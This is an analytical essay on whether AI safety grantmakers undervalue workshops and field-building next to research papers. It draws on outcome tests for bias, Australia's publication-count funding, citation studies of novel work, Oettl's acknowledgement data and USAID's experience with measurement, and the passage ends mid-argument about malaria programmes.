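Reputation may affect how even papers are judged. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote each paper. When the reviewers' scores leave a paper on the borderline, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. Among papers already posted publicly, whose authors were therefore easy to identify, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 3.4 percentage points less often at the same scores. Among the other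 papers, the gap was only 0.2 points. This fits the suspicion that reputation matters more when the judge knows whose work it is, but the difference could have other causes, since authors choose whether to post early. A conference can try to hide authors' names, but nobody can do that for a policy adviser whose work depends mainly on legislators trusting her.

This is a good reason for a discount, but not an unlimited one. An evaluator who fears fraud can make phone calls, pay in instalments or start with a small grant. Fear of fraud is a poor excuse for rejecting every workshop if she has tried none of these.

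### Testing for bias at the margin

If unequal funding doesn't prove bias, one might look at how the funded projects turn out. The economist Gary Becker developed this approach, called the outcome test, in his work on discrimination. In his *Nobel Lecture* (1993), he criticised studies that compared mortgage approval rates for similar black and white applicants. He thought researchers should check whether the loans to black borrowers were more profitable. A bank that discriminates will accept some white applicants who are barely worth lending to and reject equally good black applicants, so its loans to black borrowers should be more profitable on average.

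The test works best on applicants who only just got through. For grants, this means comparing the barely funded workshops with the barely funded research projects. If the workshops turn out better, the funder has been holding them to a higher bar. In the example, a fair evaluator's barely funded projects are worth 15 on average in both classes. If the evaluator wrongly assumes a workshop mean of 8, the barely funded workshops are worth 16.5 on average, against 15 for research.

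*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* likewise defines bias as a departure from accurate statistical prediction. An evaluator who uses accurate beliefs about workshops as a class is unbiased by this definition, even though some excellent workshops lose funding because of the class they belong to.

Comparing all the funded projects is much easier, but it can give the wrong answer. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains why with an example about police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 75% or a 1% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 50% or a 1% chance. Officers search everybody whose chance is at least 10%, and they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers. It looks as if they search black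 drivers on weaker suspicion, but they applied the same rule to both groups.

The same thing happens with the two thousand proposals. The research the fair evaluator funds is worth 16.6 on average, and the workshops she funds are worth 15.6. The gap arises because the good evidence on research lets her pick out projects far above the bar, while the workshops she funds mostly have estimates only just above it. Somebody who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that she was biased in favour of workshops.

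Averages can also hide a real bias. Suppose an evaluator assumes that workshops are worth 9 on average, when the true mean is 10. She funds about 2 workshops, and their average value of 16.3 is still below the average for research. But the least valuable workshop she funds is worth 15.75, while the least valuable research project she funds is worth 15.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) partly solves this problem. Under its test, a group counts as facing a higher bar only if it has both a lower acceptance rate and better results among those accepted. Gaebler and Goel proved that the test is right whenever, roughly, one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls from the weakest-looking applicants to the strongest-looking.

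That condition tends to fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other, which is the only way research and workshops differ in the example. Because the evidence on research is clearer, research projects make up most of the very high estimates and most of the very low ones. With the bar at 5, the fair evaluator accepts fewer research projects than workshops, and the accepted research turns out better, so the combined test would wrongly indicate a bias against research. With the bar at 15, the test is correctly inconclusive for the fair evaluator, but it also fails to detect the evaluator who assumes a mean of 9.

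### Why nobody has run the test on AI safety grants

The conference study shows the kind of data one would need. Ibrahim and colleagues had scores and decisions for 31,711 submissions from 2019 to 2025, of which 10,416 were near the borderline. The conference also publishes rejected papers, and the researchers could trace about 70% of those to a later record. They could therefore check whether papers from less prestigious institutions, both accepted and rejected, did unusually well, as one would expect if area chairs had held them to a higher bar. In 27 comparisons across prestige, country and gender, they found no case where a lower acceptance rate went with better later results.

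They were careful not to say that this ruled out bias. If area chairs use an author's institution as an accurate guide to quality, barely accepted papers from every institution will do equally well and the test will find nothing, even though the conference hides names to stop chairs from doing this. The outcome test can detect a funder's false beliefs about workshops, but it can't show whether a funder with true beliefs should have made more effort to learn about the individual workshop.

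AI safety has nothing like these records. Funders don't usually publish the proposals they reject, and a rejected workshop often never takes place, so it leaves no later record. Samples are also small. The conference study had roughly 3,600 to 3,900 effective observations for each comparison of accepted papers, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. If precision falls with the square root of the sample size, a similar comparison with 100 grants could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a fairly serious bias.

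The hardest problem is deciding what counts as turning out well. Ibrahim and colleagues relied heavily on citations, which are a debatable measure even when every project is a paper. Comparing workshops with papers by citations would build the suspected bias into the test. Nobody can observe how much a single grant of either kind lowered the risk of catastrophe.

The Long-Term Future Fund's old scores are probably the closest thing to usable data, because the fund had a numerical threshold. A researcher with access to the scores could take the field-building and research grants that scored just above the threshold and ask experienced people, several years later, how each had gone. But those people would know more about the papers that came from research grants than about the workshops that came from field-building grants.

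## What science funding shows

In 1995 the Australian government began to count publications in the formula that divided research money among its universities. External research income carried far more weight, but anyone could calculate how much money a paper brought in, and the figures soon became common knowledge. *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) put the value of one publication unit at A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002. A refereed article earned one unit and a book earned five. The formula did not account for quality, so an article in *Nature* brought a university as much as one in an obscure journal.

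This was an accidental test of part of the third premise, that people move towards whatever evaluators reward. If they do, Australian academics should have published more after universities started reporting their publications in 1993, and mostly where it was easiest to get published. Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index into four groups by how often their articles were cited, then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each group.

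| Journals, by average citations | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top group | −2% | +28% |
| Second group | −8% | +15% |
| Third group | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom group | −4% | +100% |

Butler then looked for other explanations. New institutions had joined the university sector, but they produced less than a third of the extra output, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and CSIRO, the national research organisation, had no such formula, and their output showed no turning point at that time. The rise in university output appeared in every field. In a roughly parallel case, Spain began paying scientists bonuses for articles in prestigious journals in 1989, and Spanish output in the indexed journals climbed well above its earlier trend.

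This evidence comes from one country and one reform. In 1988 Australia had also turned teaching colleges and institutes of technology into universities, some of which grew very quickly from a small base. Results also varied between universities. Output grew faster in the later period at 24 of the 28 that Butler examined. Of those, 15 increased their output most in the bottom group of journals, but James Cook University increased its output most in the top group. The formula paid universities rather than researchers, and researchers also had to satisfy grant panels, promotion committees and colleagues in their discipline.

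### Did the papers get worse?

The main dispute is whether funding by output lowered the quality of Australian research. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, concluded that output had risen significantly while its impact had declined. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, redid the analysis with longer time series and found that Australia had increased both its share of the world's research and the quality of its work. They concluded that if funding by output affected quality at all, the effect was positive. They also had trouble finding the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compared the two conclusions and asked how to explain the disagreement.

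Part of the answer may be that total impact and average quality can move in opposite directions. Suppose Australian universities start with 100 papers, 25 in each of the four groups of journals, and each group grows by the percentage in the table. The counts become about 32 in the best journals and 29, 39 and 50 in the others. Total impact has probably gone up, because the best journals have seven more papers, but their share of all papers has fallen from 25% to 21%. Butler's table could therefore be right even if Australian science as a whole had more impact than before. This doesn't settle the whole dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues also say that quality rose.

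Norway's formula, unlike Australia's, takes quality into account, and a comparison of the two credited Norway with better results. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, a reply to that comparison, argues that its conclusions contradict its own evidence. The Australian case is therefore good evidence that paying for papers produces more papers, but not that it produces worse research.

Butler counted papers, so the table also can't show whether academics neglected work that nobody measured, which is the worry in the multitask model. For example, they could have published more by spending less time with their students.

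But the government also paid universities for training research students. Based on the amounts and weights that Butler lists for 2002, about A$390 million of university funding depended on the numbers of postgraduate research students and the degrees they completed, more than four times the A$89 million that depended on publications. A government can count trained people if they finish with a degree. A degree is only a proxy for skill, just as a paper is only a proxy for insight, but this funding undermines the idea that funding by numbers must favour papers over training. Trained people are harder to count in AI safety field-building, because a short course or a summer of mentoring doesn't end with a comparable qualification.

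The formula was hard to get rid of once universities depended on it. In 1999 the government proposed dropping publication counts, saying they had probably stimulated volume at the expense of quality. But more than half the universities, particularly the smaller ones, got a larger share of their money from publications than the formula's 10% weight implied, and one got over 40%. The vice-chancellors' committee argued that publications were "the only measure able to fulfil all the requirements", and the government kept them. Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and checking its publication data cost more than the publications earned. When a funder adopts a convenient count, those who benefit from it may defend it.

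### New ideas and short citation windows

One reason to prefer citations to a raw count of papers is that a university can pay its staff to publish a dull paper but can't make anyone else cite it. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) examined how well citations identify unusual research. They checked which journals were cited in each of 1,056,936 articles from 2001, across all disciplines. They counted an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. For example, a biology article would score well if it was the first to cite a particular biology journal together with a fluid mechanics journal.

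Only 11% of the articles contained any new pair, and most of those contained just one. The researchers called an article "highly novel" if it scored in the top 1% of its field. They report on VoxEU that over 14 years these articles had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary ones of becoming a "big hit", meaning one of the 1% most cited in their field and year. Their citation counts also varied more, as one would expect of risky work, and most still had no great success. If about 1% of ordinary articles become big hits, 40% higher odds means about 1.4%, so a funder would have to support roughly 250 highly novel articles to get one extra big hit.

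Novel research can take years to become highly cited, which is a problem for evaluators. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They moved ahead from the fourth year, while moderately novel articles took at least nine years to do so. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) was 18% lower than for comparable ordinary articles. Their citation advantage came entirely from other fields, so a reviewer from their own field might well miss their value.

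A funder who looks at citations when deciding whether to renew a grant after two years will tend to underrate the researchers with the best chance of a very large success, who are the people a hits-based funder most wants to keep. Early citation counts for novel work are too low on average, whereas the noisy readings on workshops in the earlier example were wrong in both directions. A fair evaluator who knew this would adjust her estimate upwards. If she didn't, she would be marking the work down by more than the evidence warrants, which is the second premise.

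But Wang and colleagues didn't study funders. They showed that a common indicator would mislead anyone who relied on it, but they didn't observe anyone relying on it. Their measure of novelty is rough. A researcher can cite an odd pair of journals for a trivial reason, or have a new idea while citing the usual ones. The data leave out articles that no journal would accept, which may hide the worst of the bias. The delay could also be shorter in AI safety than it was across all of science in 2001.

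Novel papers and ordinary papers are both legible outputs, so the finding bears mainly on which alignment research gets done. A two-year citation count is more likely to undervalue a theoretical paper that connects alignment to an unfamiliar branch of economics than one that improves a popular benchmark. The finding gives no direct reason to think that funders undervalue workshops.

### What coauthors lose when a helpful scientist dies

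Scientists record some of the help they get in the acknowledgements at the end of their papers. In 1965, for instance, an immunologist thanked two colleagues at the Sloan-Kettering Institute for "their suggestions and encouragement". *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) used such acknowledgements to measure how helpful scientists were, then examined what happened to their coauthors' work after the scientists died.

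Oettl used software to extract the names of people thanked in 50,541 articles published in *The Journal of Immunology* between 1950 and 2007. The average article thanked about three people. Scientists counted as highly helpful if they had been in the top fifth by number of thanks in any one year, which required at least three mentions in 1995. They counted as highly productive if they had been in the top 5% of immunologists both for citations and for publications weighted by the journal's impact factor.

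Oettl studied how coauthors' output changed after a scientist died, because a death ends the relationship for a reason that usually has nothing to do with how good the coauthor is. Comparing the coauthors of helpful and unhelpful scientists would have proved little, since scientists choose whom they work with, and good ones may choose each other. Oettl found 149 suitable immunologists who had died between 1978 and 2008, and matched each with another who had a similar career but didn't die that year. The main outcome was what the coauthors published *without* the dead scientist, again weighted by impact factor, so any fall was more than the end of their joint papers.

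| Type of scientist | Number who died | Average papers | Average acknowledgements | Change in coauthors' weighted output, compared with a nonstar's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-star (productive and helpful) | 35 | 83 | 11.5 | −16% |
| Maven (helpful only) | 28 | 28 | 3.3 | −14% |
| Lone wolf (productive only) | 17 | 59 | 1.9 | No clear change |
| Nonstar (neither) | 69 | 23 | 0.4 | Baseline |

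The mavens had written about half as many papers as the lone wolves, yet their coauthors' work suffered more when they died. After a maven or an all-star died, their coauthors published about as many papers as expected after a nonstar's death, so counting papers would not have revealed the loss. But those papers appeared in less prestigious journals, and later work cited them 22% less for the coauthors of all-stars and 27% less for the coauthors of mavens.

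An evaluator who judged scientists only by their own output would also have wrongly concluded that productive scientists help everyone around them. When Oettl grouped all the highly productive scientists together, their coauthors' weighted output fell by 12% after they died. But it fell by 20% for the all-stars' coauthors and rose by about 12% for the lone wolves' coauthors. Oettl suggests that the lone wolves had been taking up their coauthors' time.

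The kind of help may matter too. Losing somebody known for conceptual help, such as criticism and advice, led to a drop of about 15% for coauthors, compared with about 10% after losing somebody known for supplying materials such as antibodies. Losing a technical assistant had no clear effect. Oettl's explanation is that a laboratory can find another supplier of mice but can't easily replace a good critic. This is plausible, though the gap between 15% and 10% is about as large as the statistical error in either figure.

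### How far to trust the result

Oettl's averages imply that the unseen contribution is very large. After the 28 mavens died, their coauthors had a combined 10,121 years of publishing and averaged 10.4 impact-weighted points a year. If that average was 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, the coauthors lost about 600 points for each maven who died. A typical maven's own papers totaled only about 108 points over a career. Some of the 600 is double counting, because coauthors also write papers with each other. But even dividing by five, the usual number of authors on a maven's paper, leaves a loss of about 120 points, slightly more than the maven's own career total.

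There are reasons to be a little suspicious of an effect that large. The average maven had received only 3.3 acknowledgements and the average lone wolf 1.9, so whether a scientist counted as "helpful" or "unhelpful" depended on very few acknowledgements in one journal. There were also only 17 lone wolves. Oettl calculated the margins of error as if each pair of scientist and coauthor were independent, although all the coauthors of one dead scientist share the same loss, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the published figures.

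People also thank powerful colleagues to flatter them. If flattery explained the result, leaving out scientists who had ever been editors of the journal should have weakened it, but the result hardly changed when Oettl did this. Leaving out the coauthors' articles in that journal reduced the effects only slightly. Lone wolves may also have been helpful but were rewarded with coauthorship instead of thanks. They would then often appear in the middle of the author list, where minor contributors usually go, but mavens appeared there more often.

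Even if the coauthors' loss is real, the field may lose less than they do. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the scientists' fields, but outsiders published markedly more. Those scientists were eminent rather than especially helpful, so the finding doesn't contradict Oettl's. But it does mean that one can't treat the sum of the coauthors' losses as the loss to science. Oettl also mentions research on scientists the Nazis dismissed from German universities, which found no effect on their remaining department colleagues.

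Oettl's work is the best evidence so far that publication records leave out something valuable. It supports the first premise of the charge against AI safety funders, and it makes the fourth more plausible by suggesting that some of the unseen work is worth a lot. It can't establish that anyone undervalued the mavens. Their universities may have known who gave good advice and paid them accordingly, or colleagues may have done them favours in return. Oettl acknowledges having no data on pay.

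### What a publication record can still tell a funder

The same figures give some support to evaluators who rely on papers. Of the 52 highly productive immunologists, 35 (67%) were also highly helpful, compared with 28 of the other 97 (29%). A funder who selected only the highly productive immunologists would therefore have found highly helpful ones more often than by choosing at random, but would have missed 28 of the 63 (44%).

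The connection may be weaker than those percentages suggest, because a scientist with a long career has more chances both to publish a lot in some year and to be thanked a lot in some year. Among all immunologists in 1995 alone, the correlation between acknowledgements and citations was only 0.17, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. A publication record is an easy first clue to who is helpful, but it isn't enough to judge by on its own.

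All this evidence comes from a time when writing a paper took a lot of work. Even a mediocre paper meant that somebody had probably spent months on a problem. Language models have made polished papers much easier to produce, so a long list of them is weaker evidence of effort or skill than it was. Specialists can still check whether an argument is sound, but they have more papers to check and can no longer use clumsy writing to screen out the careless ones.

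In the example of the two thousand proposals, suppose that papers that are easy to produce raise the error variance for research from 4 to 16. If the evaluator realises this, she should require a reading of 20 instead of 16.25. She will then fund about 39 research projects instead of 81, and still fund 6 workshops. The gap between research and workshops shrinks, but only because research has become harder to judge.

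If she doesn't realise it and keeps her old threshold, she will fund about 135 research projects, with an average value of 14.6. That is below the bar of 15, so on average she would do better to spend the money elsewhere. Under Australia's old formula, a surge in easily produced papers wouldn't have cost the government more, because the formula divided a fixed sum. But each article would have earned less, and money would have moved towards the universities whose paper counts grew fastest.

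## What development aid shows

Taxpayers pay for development aid they will never see, and the people who receive it have no vote on the agency's budget. Legislators and auditors therefore ask aid agencies to prove that the money did some good, and numbers are the easiest proof to pass along. Aid agencies have faced these demands for decades, so they have a much longer record than AI safety funders of how the demands affect which projects they choose.

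The US Agency for International Development (USAID) is the extreme case. Andrew Natsios, who ran it in the early 2000s, described in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) how inspectors, budget officials and congressional committees came to dominate its work. A 1993 law required all federal agencies to set measurable goals and report on them. USAID went further than most because the State Department was trying to absorb it, and its then head, Brian Atwood, hoped to win over its enemies with numbers. A university research centre later ranked USAID first among 24 federal departments and agencies for its performance reporting, yet critics still complained that it couldn't show results. One former mission director told Natsios that reporting and budgeting took up almost eight months of every year.

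Auditors also treated some kinds of work more leniently than others. Herbert Beckington, a Marine general who was USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, attacked long-term development projects for missed deadlines and poor paperwork. He left the disaster relief office alone, although it often worked in civil wars, where money is very hard to trace. Natsios, who directed that office, concluded that relief was safe from such attacks because it was fast and popular and had visible results.

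Even without hostile auditors, managers may prefer too much control. MandE News, a website about monitoring and evaluation, explains that people notice when loose control lets staff do things they shouldn't, but usually don't notice when tight control keeps staff from doing things they should. Grantmakers are in much the same position, because a workshop that goes badly embarrasses them, but nobody notices if they fail to fund one that would have gone well.

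### Natsios on what gets measured

Natsios calls it a central principle of development that the easier a programme is to measure, the less transformational it is. He divides USAID's work into delivering goods and services such as vaccines and bed nets, building local institutions, and talking to governments about reform. An agency can vaccinate children largely by itself and count them afterwards. If it trains a health ministry to do this, the results depend on the ministry and may take years to appear.

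Natsios's favourite example is scholarships. USAID awarded 17,000 to 18,000 of them in the 1980s to officials and others from poor countries, and its staff repeatedly told him that no other type of programme had worked so well. By 2010 it awarded fewer than 1,000 a year, which he blames on demands for outcome data that can't be collected quickly for scholarships. The drop is about 95% if the earlier figure is annual, but may be only about 40% if it covers the whole decade, and he doesn't make clear which it is.

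USAID also organised the conventions that wrote Afghanistan's constitution, and Natsios asks how anyone could have quantified that work. The question is fair, but the Taliban set the constitution aside when they returned to power in 2021, so anyone who doubted in 2004 that the work would last was right.

Research also lost funding. For twenty years USAID supplied over 90% of the budget of the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's research centre, which studied property rights for the poor. It also supported dozens of other local think tanks, but by 2010 that support was declining because they struggled to produce measurable outcomes. Research lost out to bed nets because Congress cared about whether lives had improved, and a paper is poor evidence of that. In AI safety, by contrast, critics say that evaluators favour research because papers are easy to judge. Their complaint is therefore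 specific to AI safety's evaluators, many of whom can read a technical paper and have no equivalent of a mortality rate to look at.

The budget moved in the direction Natsios describes. Health rose from about 6% of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008, while programmes for the rule of law and good governance got 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. But he admits that health had other advantages. American farmers may oppose aid to foreign farmers, but no domestic lobby opposes health aid, and there was also an AIDS epidemic to address.

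The response to that epidemic is the best counterexample to his principle. The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), begun in 2003, was centralised and standardised, and put heavy emphasis on counting patients. Its main count was flawed because it included everyone who came to a clinic for drugs, many of whom never returned. Natsios considers PEPFAR a great success as emergency relief but not as development, since it did little at first to build institutions. According to Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, however, death rates fell visibly within a few years in the 14 countries PEPFAR focused on, and the spread of AIDS drugs explains about a third of Africa's faster economic growth in the 2000s. If that is roughly right, one of the most heavily measured aid programmes ever was also transformational.

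According to Asterisk, some health economists had thought AIDS drugs for Africa were a waste of money, because condoms and public awareness seemed to save more lives per dollar. PEPFAR is therefore an awkward example for both sides, since its results were easy to count but it would not have been chosen on the best available cost-effectiveness figures.

Natsios's case for democracy programmes also relies on measurement. USAID commissioned outside researchers to compare 20 years of its spending with standard democracy ratings, and they found a positive effect, some of which appeared only after a delay. This supports his complaint about annual targets, but it also means that the programmes' effects could be measured over a longer period. Similarly, when USAID's health staff were designing a network of clinics for Afghanistan in late 2001, they warned him that it would take at least six or seven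 years to show results. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26%.

### Navigation by judgment

Natsios offers examples from a career in which he was often on the losing side. Dan Honig, a scholar who had worked for a small charity in East Timor, collected data. His book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) examines when aid agencies should rely on field staff's judgment and when headquarters should control those staff through targets and rules. A related article, *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018), presents the statistics.

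The article covers 9,312 projects that nine agencies completed between 1994 and 2013, and the book's full database has more than 14,000. The agencies include the World Bank, the European Commission and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID). Each project had an overall success rating, which Honig converted to a scale from 1 to 6. He measured how unpredictable a country was with the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 to 25 and combines security, governance, and economic and social development.

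Autonomy was harder to measure. Honig built a score between 0 and 1 from surveys that monitored an international agreement on aid. For example, an agency scored higher if it used the recipient country's own financial and purchasing systems, or if its government didn't require it to buy goods from the donor country. These are indirect signs that an agency trusts people in the field and isn't under much political pressure. As a check, he asked 28 aid experts how free each agency's field offices were to make important decisions, and their answers correlated with the score at 0.73.

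All the agencies did worse in more fragile countries, but the autonomous ones declined much less. In Honig's basic model, the change in a project's rating for each extra point of fragility is

−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

The least autonomous agency in the data scored 0.56 for autonomy, so its ratings fall by about 0.055 for each point of country fragility. The most autonomous, DFID, scored 0.80, and its ratings fall by about 0.006 per point. Nigeria was ten points more fragile than Armenia in 2014. A difference of that size lowers the first agency's ratings by more than half a point and DFID's by about 0.06.

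Honig's explanation is that field staff have "soft information", which they can use but can't prove to headquarters. They may sense that a minister is about to lose his job, for instance, and quietly start working with his civil servants instead. Staff who must justify everything with verifiable data have little reason to learn such things.

If Honig is right, autonomy should matter most where results are hard to verify. In a 2014 working paper, also called *Navigation by Judgment*, he found no relationship between autonomy and success in building infrastructure and similar tasks, but a strong one in related administrative work. Some of his estimates for administrative work are too large to believe. The one for managing transport systems, based on 39 projects, implies that DFID's ratings would rise by more than three points out of six in a country ten points more fragile. The estimate for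 all administrative and policy work, based on 1,530 projects, is more reasonable. It implies that the same increase in fragility would lower the least autonomous agency's ratings by about 0.4 points and leave DFID's unchanged.

### Eight projects in pairs

Honig also directly compared four pairs of USAID and DFID projects. Liberia and South Africa each had one pair in health and one in building government capacity.

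In South Africa, USAID and DFID both wanted to help municipalities manage their money and services. USAID sent trainers to teach set topics such as debt management, and counted how many people came. DFID placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years, who assessed the situation, wrote their own work plans and reported on their progress. USAID met its targets, but someone involved in the project described the count as "bums on seats", and people who had worked on it thought the training did little. Honig reports in *The Power of Letting Go* (2019) that one long-serving manager, whose municipality had received both training and an adviser from USAID, couldn't remember the agency. The results of DFID's project were uneven, but the South African government used it as a model for its own.

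Liberia's health minister wanted an office of financial management because his ministry hadn't produced a financial statement in over ten years. USAID declined to support it, but DFID agreed. DFID's staff soon judged that the wrong people were running the new office and had them replaced before there was any data on its performance, and by 2014 the office was thriving.

Relying on judgment did not always work better than using targets. In slides for a 2019 talk, Honig gives the South African health pair, which concerned HIV and AIDS, as a case where an agency can rely on judgment too much. Of his four settings, this one suited targets best, because South Africa was the more predictable country and health delivery was easier to verify than municipal reform. He also strongly supports paying for performance in delivering vaccines or building roads. He objects to agencies managing by a count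 that is a poor guide to what they want, but he never argues that they should stop counting.

### What the design can't rule out

The most important limit is that each agency rates projects by its own standards, so Honig could only compare an agency's own results across countries. He found that DFID's line is flatter but couldn't tell from the ratings whether it is higher. In principle, an autonomous agency could do equally badly everywhere and still produce this pattern. Only the four paired cases address that possibility.

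The comparison also covers only nine agencies, each with one fixed autonomy score, so any other difference between the freer agencies and the rest could explain the result. The freer ones may hire better people, for example. *Choices, choices*, a commentary from the International Growth Centre, asks whether agencies should give employees more autonomy or just choose them better. Honig tested whether autonomy was a proxy for being a good donor in general, and his result held, but a test on nine agencies can't settle much.

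USAID isn't one of the nine. Its autonomy score was 0.36, which put it 30th of the 33 agencies that Honig could score, and none of the bottom ten shared usable data. USAID inspired much of his argument, but its score is well outside the range in which he tested it.

The ratings may be biased, because agencies mostly judge their own projects. The result barely changed when Honig controlled for whether staff, an internal evaluation office or an outside contractor had done the rating. It weakened when he controlled for both country and type of work. In that model, the least autonomous agency's ratings fell by only about 0.26 points more than DFID's for every ten extra points of fragility, compared with 0.49 in the basic model, and the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

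The municipal comparison has a simpler problem, which is that an adviser who stays for two years will probably achieve more than a trainer who stays for a day, whoever controls them. Honig replies, in effect, that USAID chose the trainers because of the demand for numbers. He reports in his working paper that USAID considered resident advisers and initially rejected them, partly because their work would have been hard to measure consistently. This is good evidence that measurement influenced the choice of project, but it doesn't show how much of DFID's success came from freedom and how much from extra time.

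### Paying for results

Even DFID had trouble with targets. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which scrutinises British aid for Parliament, found in *DFID's Approach to Delivering Impact* (2015) that the department's emphasis on results had brought more discipline and accountability, but had also drawn attention towards short-term, measurable results and away from lasting change. The South African projects Honig studied date from the 2000s, so DFID may have become more like USAID by the time of the review. If so, political security protects an agency's judgment only as long as the agency remains secure.

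Some donors go further and pay only when a project reaches an agreed result. In the best-known experiment, Basinga and colleagues (2011) compared clinics in Rwanda that earned bonuses for particular services with clinics that received the same amount of extra money unconditionally. The bonuses led more women to give birth in clinics and brought in more young children for check-ups. They didn't increase the number of women who completed four prenatal visits or the number of children who were fully vaccinated. Services improved most when they earned the highest bonuses and took staff the least effort, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Still, clinic births are worth encouraging, and the bonuses increased them more than the unconditional money did.

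Across a wider set of projects, *Payment by Results in Development Aid* (Clist, 2016) found no evidence that paying for results made recipients much more innovative or independent. The mix of successes and failures was similar to that of other aid. Paying for results therefore seems to help less than its supporters hoped and do less harm than Natsios's argument might suggest.

### The case for trials

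Honig's findings rest on the assumption that experienced people on the ground can usually tell what is working. Randomised trials have given good reasons to doubt this. In a trial, researchers decide by lottery which villages or schools get a programme first, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the programme. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for bringing this method to the study of poverty.

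A trial in Kenya found that giving schools textbooks didn't raise average test scores, though it had seemed an obviously good idea. The books were in English, the third language of many pupils, and only the strongest students benefited. Trials in six countries found that small loans to poor entrepreneurs, which had a worldwide reputation for ending poverty, had modest benefits but didn't transform lives. By contrast, treating schoolchildren for worms cost very little and noticeably improved attendance in a Kenyan trial, although other researchers have disputed parts of the analysis. The people who promoted textbooks and small loans had plenty of field experience, and many had moving stories about individuals. If workshops and fellowships in AI safety rely on the same kind of evidence, an evaluator has some reason to discount it.

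Benjamin Olken tested top-down control in a trial on village road projects in Indonesia. He had government auditors check some projects and encouraged villagers to monitor others. The audits substantially reduced the money that went missing, while the villagers' participation made little difference on average. Less auditing therefore isn't always better, though Natsios may be right that auditors harmed USAID.

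Critics say trials change which questions people ask. Martin Ravallion, a former research director at the World Bank, argued in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2018) that researchers can randomise only some kinds of programme. They can assign bed nets to households by lottery, but not a central bank or a port to a country. If donors insist on trials, knowledge and money will both shift towards programmes that can be randomised.

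In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the economist Lant Pritchett describes development as "getting to Denmark", a national transformation in which the economy becomes far more productive and the government becomes able to do its job. He objects to treating development as a search for the best intervention. On his view, even a perfect set of bed-net trials would leave out most of what made rich countries rich.

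Much of the dispute is about whether outsiders can influence such a transformation. Suppose a reform would be worth $10 billion to a country. A $10 million advisory programme would pay for itself if it raised the chance of the reform by just 0.1 percentage points. No trial could detect so small a change, so a funder that insisted on trials would reject the programme even if it were an excellent investment. But anyone with an ambitious plan can make the same calculation, and nobody can prove that the plan raises the chance of success at all. Supporters of trials can fairly say that economists have a poor record of predicting which reforms produce growth.

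Randomised trials are a good way to choose among programmes that they can test, and their results have contradicted confident experts often enough to justify some suspicion of untested work. But trials can't show how much of the budget should go to work that can't be randomised. A donor who funds only what has passed a trial is therefore assuming, without evidence, that the rest is worth less.

### Did good numbers protect USAID?

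Organisations often collect numbers to protect themselves, as USAID did under Atwood in the 1990s. USAID survived the attempt to absorb it, but Natsios credits Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, rather than the agency's performance reports.

President Trump paused foreign aid on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of USAID's programmes, and on July 1 the State Department took over what remained. These cuts came after USAID had spent three decades producing the kind of data its critics demanded. Even malaria work, which had some of the clearest results in aid, lost contracts.

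Measured results may have helped some aid programmes survive cuts better than others. Before Congress cancelled billions of dollars of aid in July 2025, senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR. The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy*, published that September, promised to keep paying for medicines and front-line health workers while reducing technical assistance and overheads. Natsios would have expected aid to survive in roughly that order. But PEPFAR was also a Republican president's achievement and had religious and bipartisan supporters, so political support may have protected it more than its measured results did.

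Honig treated DFID as politically secure, but Duncan Green, reviewing the book on Oxfam's blog in 2018, wondered whether it would stay as insulated as Honig thought. Two years later the British government merged DFID into the Foreign Office. The agency that relied on judgment was therefore gone five years before USAID, which relied on numbers. Two closures, both driven largely by politics, can't establish which approach is safer, but they weaken the case for giving up good projects to collect statistics meant to protect an agency.

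### Malaria and catastrophe

Coefficient Giving, an AI safety funder, differs from USAID in ways that affect how far these lessons apply. It gets most of its money from one couple's foundation and doesn't answer to Congress. By Honig's reasoning, it should face less pressure to produce numbers and be freer to rely on its staff's judgment.

The bigger difference is in feedback. Suppose a malaria programme halves the infection rate among 10,000 children from 20% to 10%. About 1,000 fewer children are infected, and a survey can detect that within a season. If the programme's managers chose the wrong proxy, such as nets handed out rather than nets in use, they will eventually see the mistake in the infection rate.

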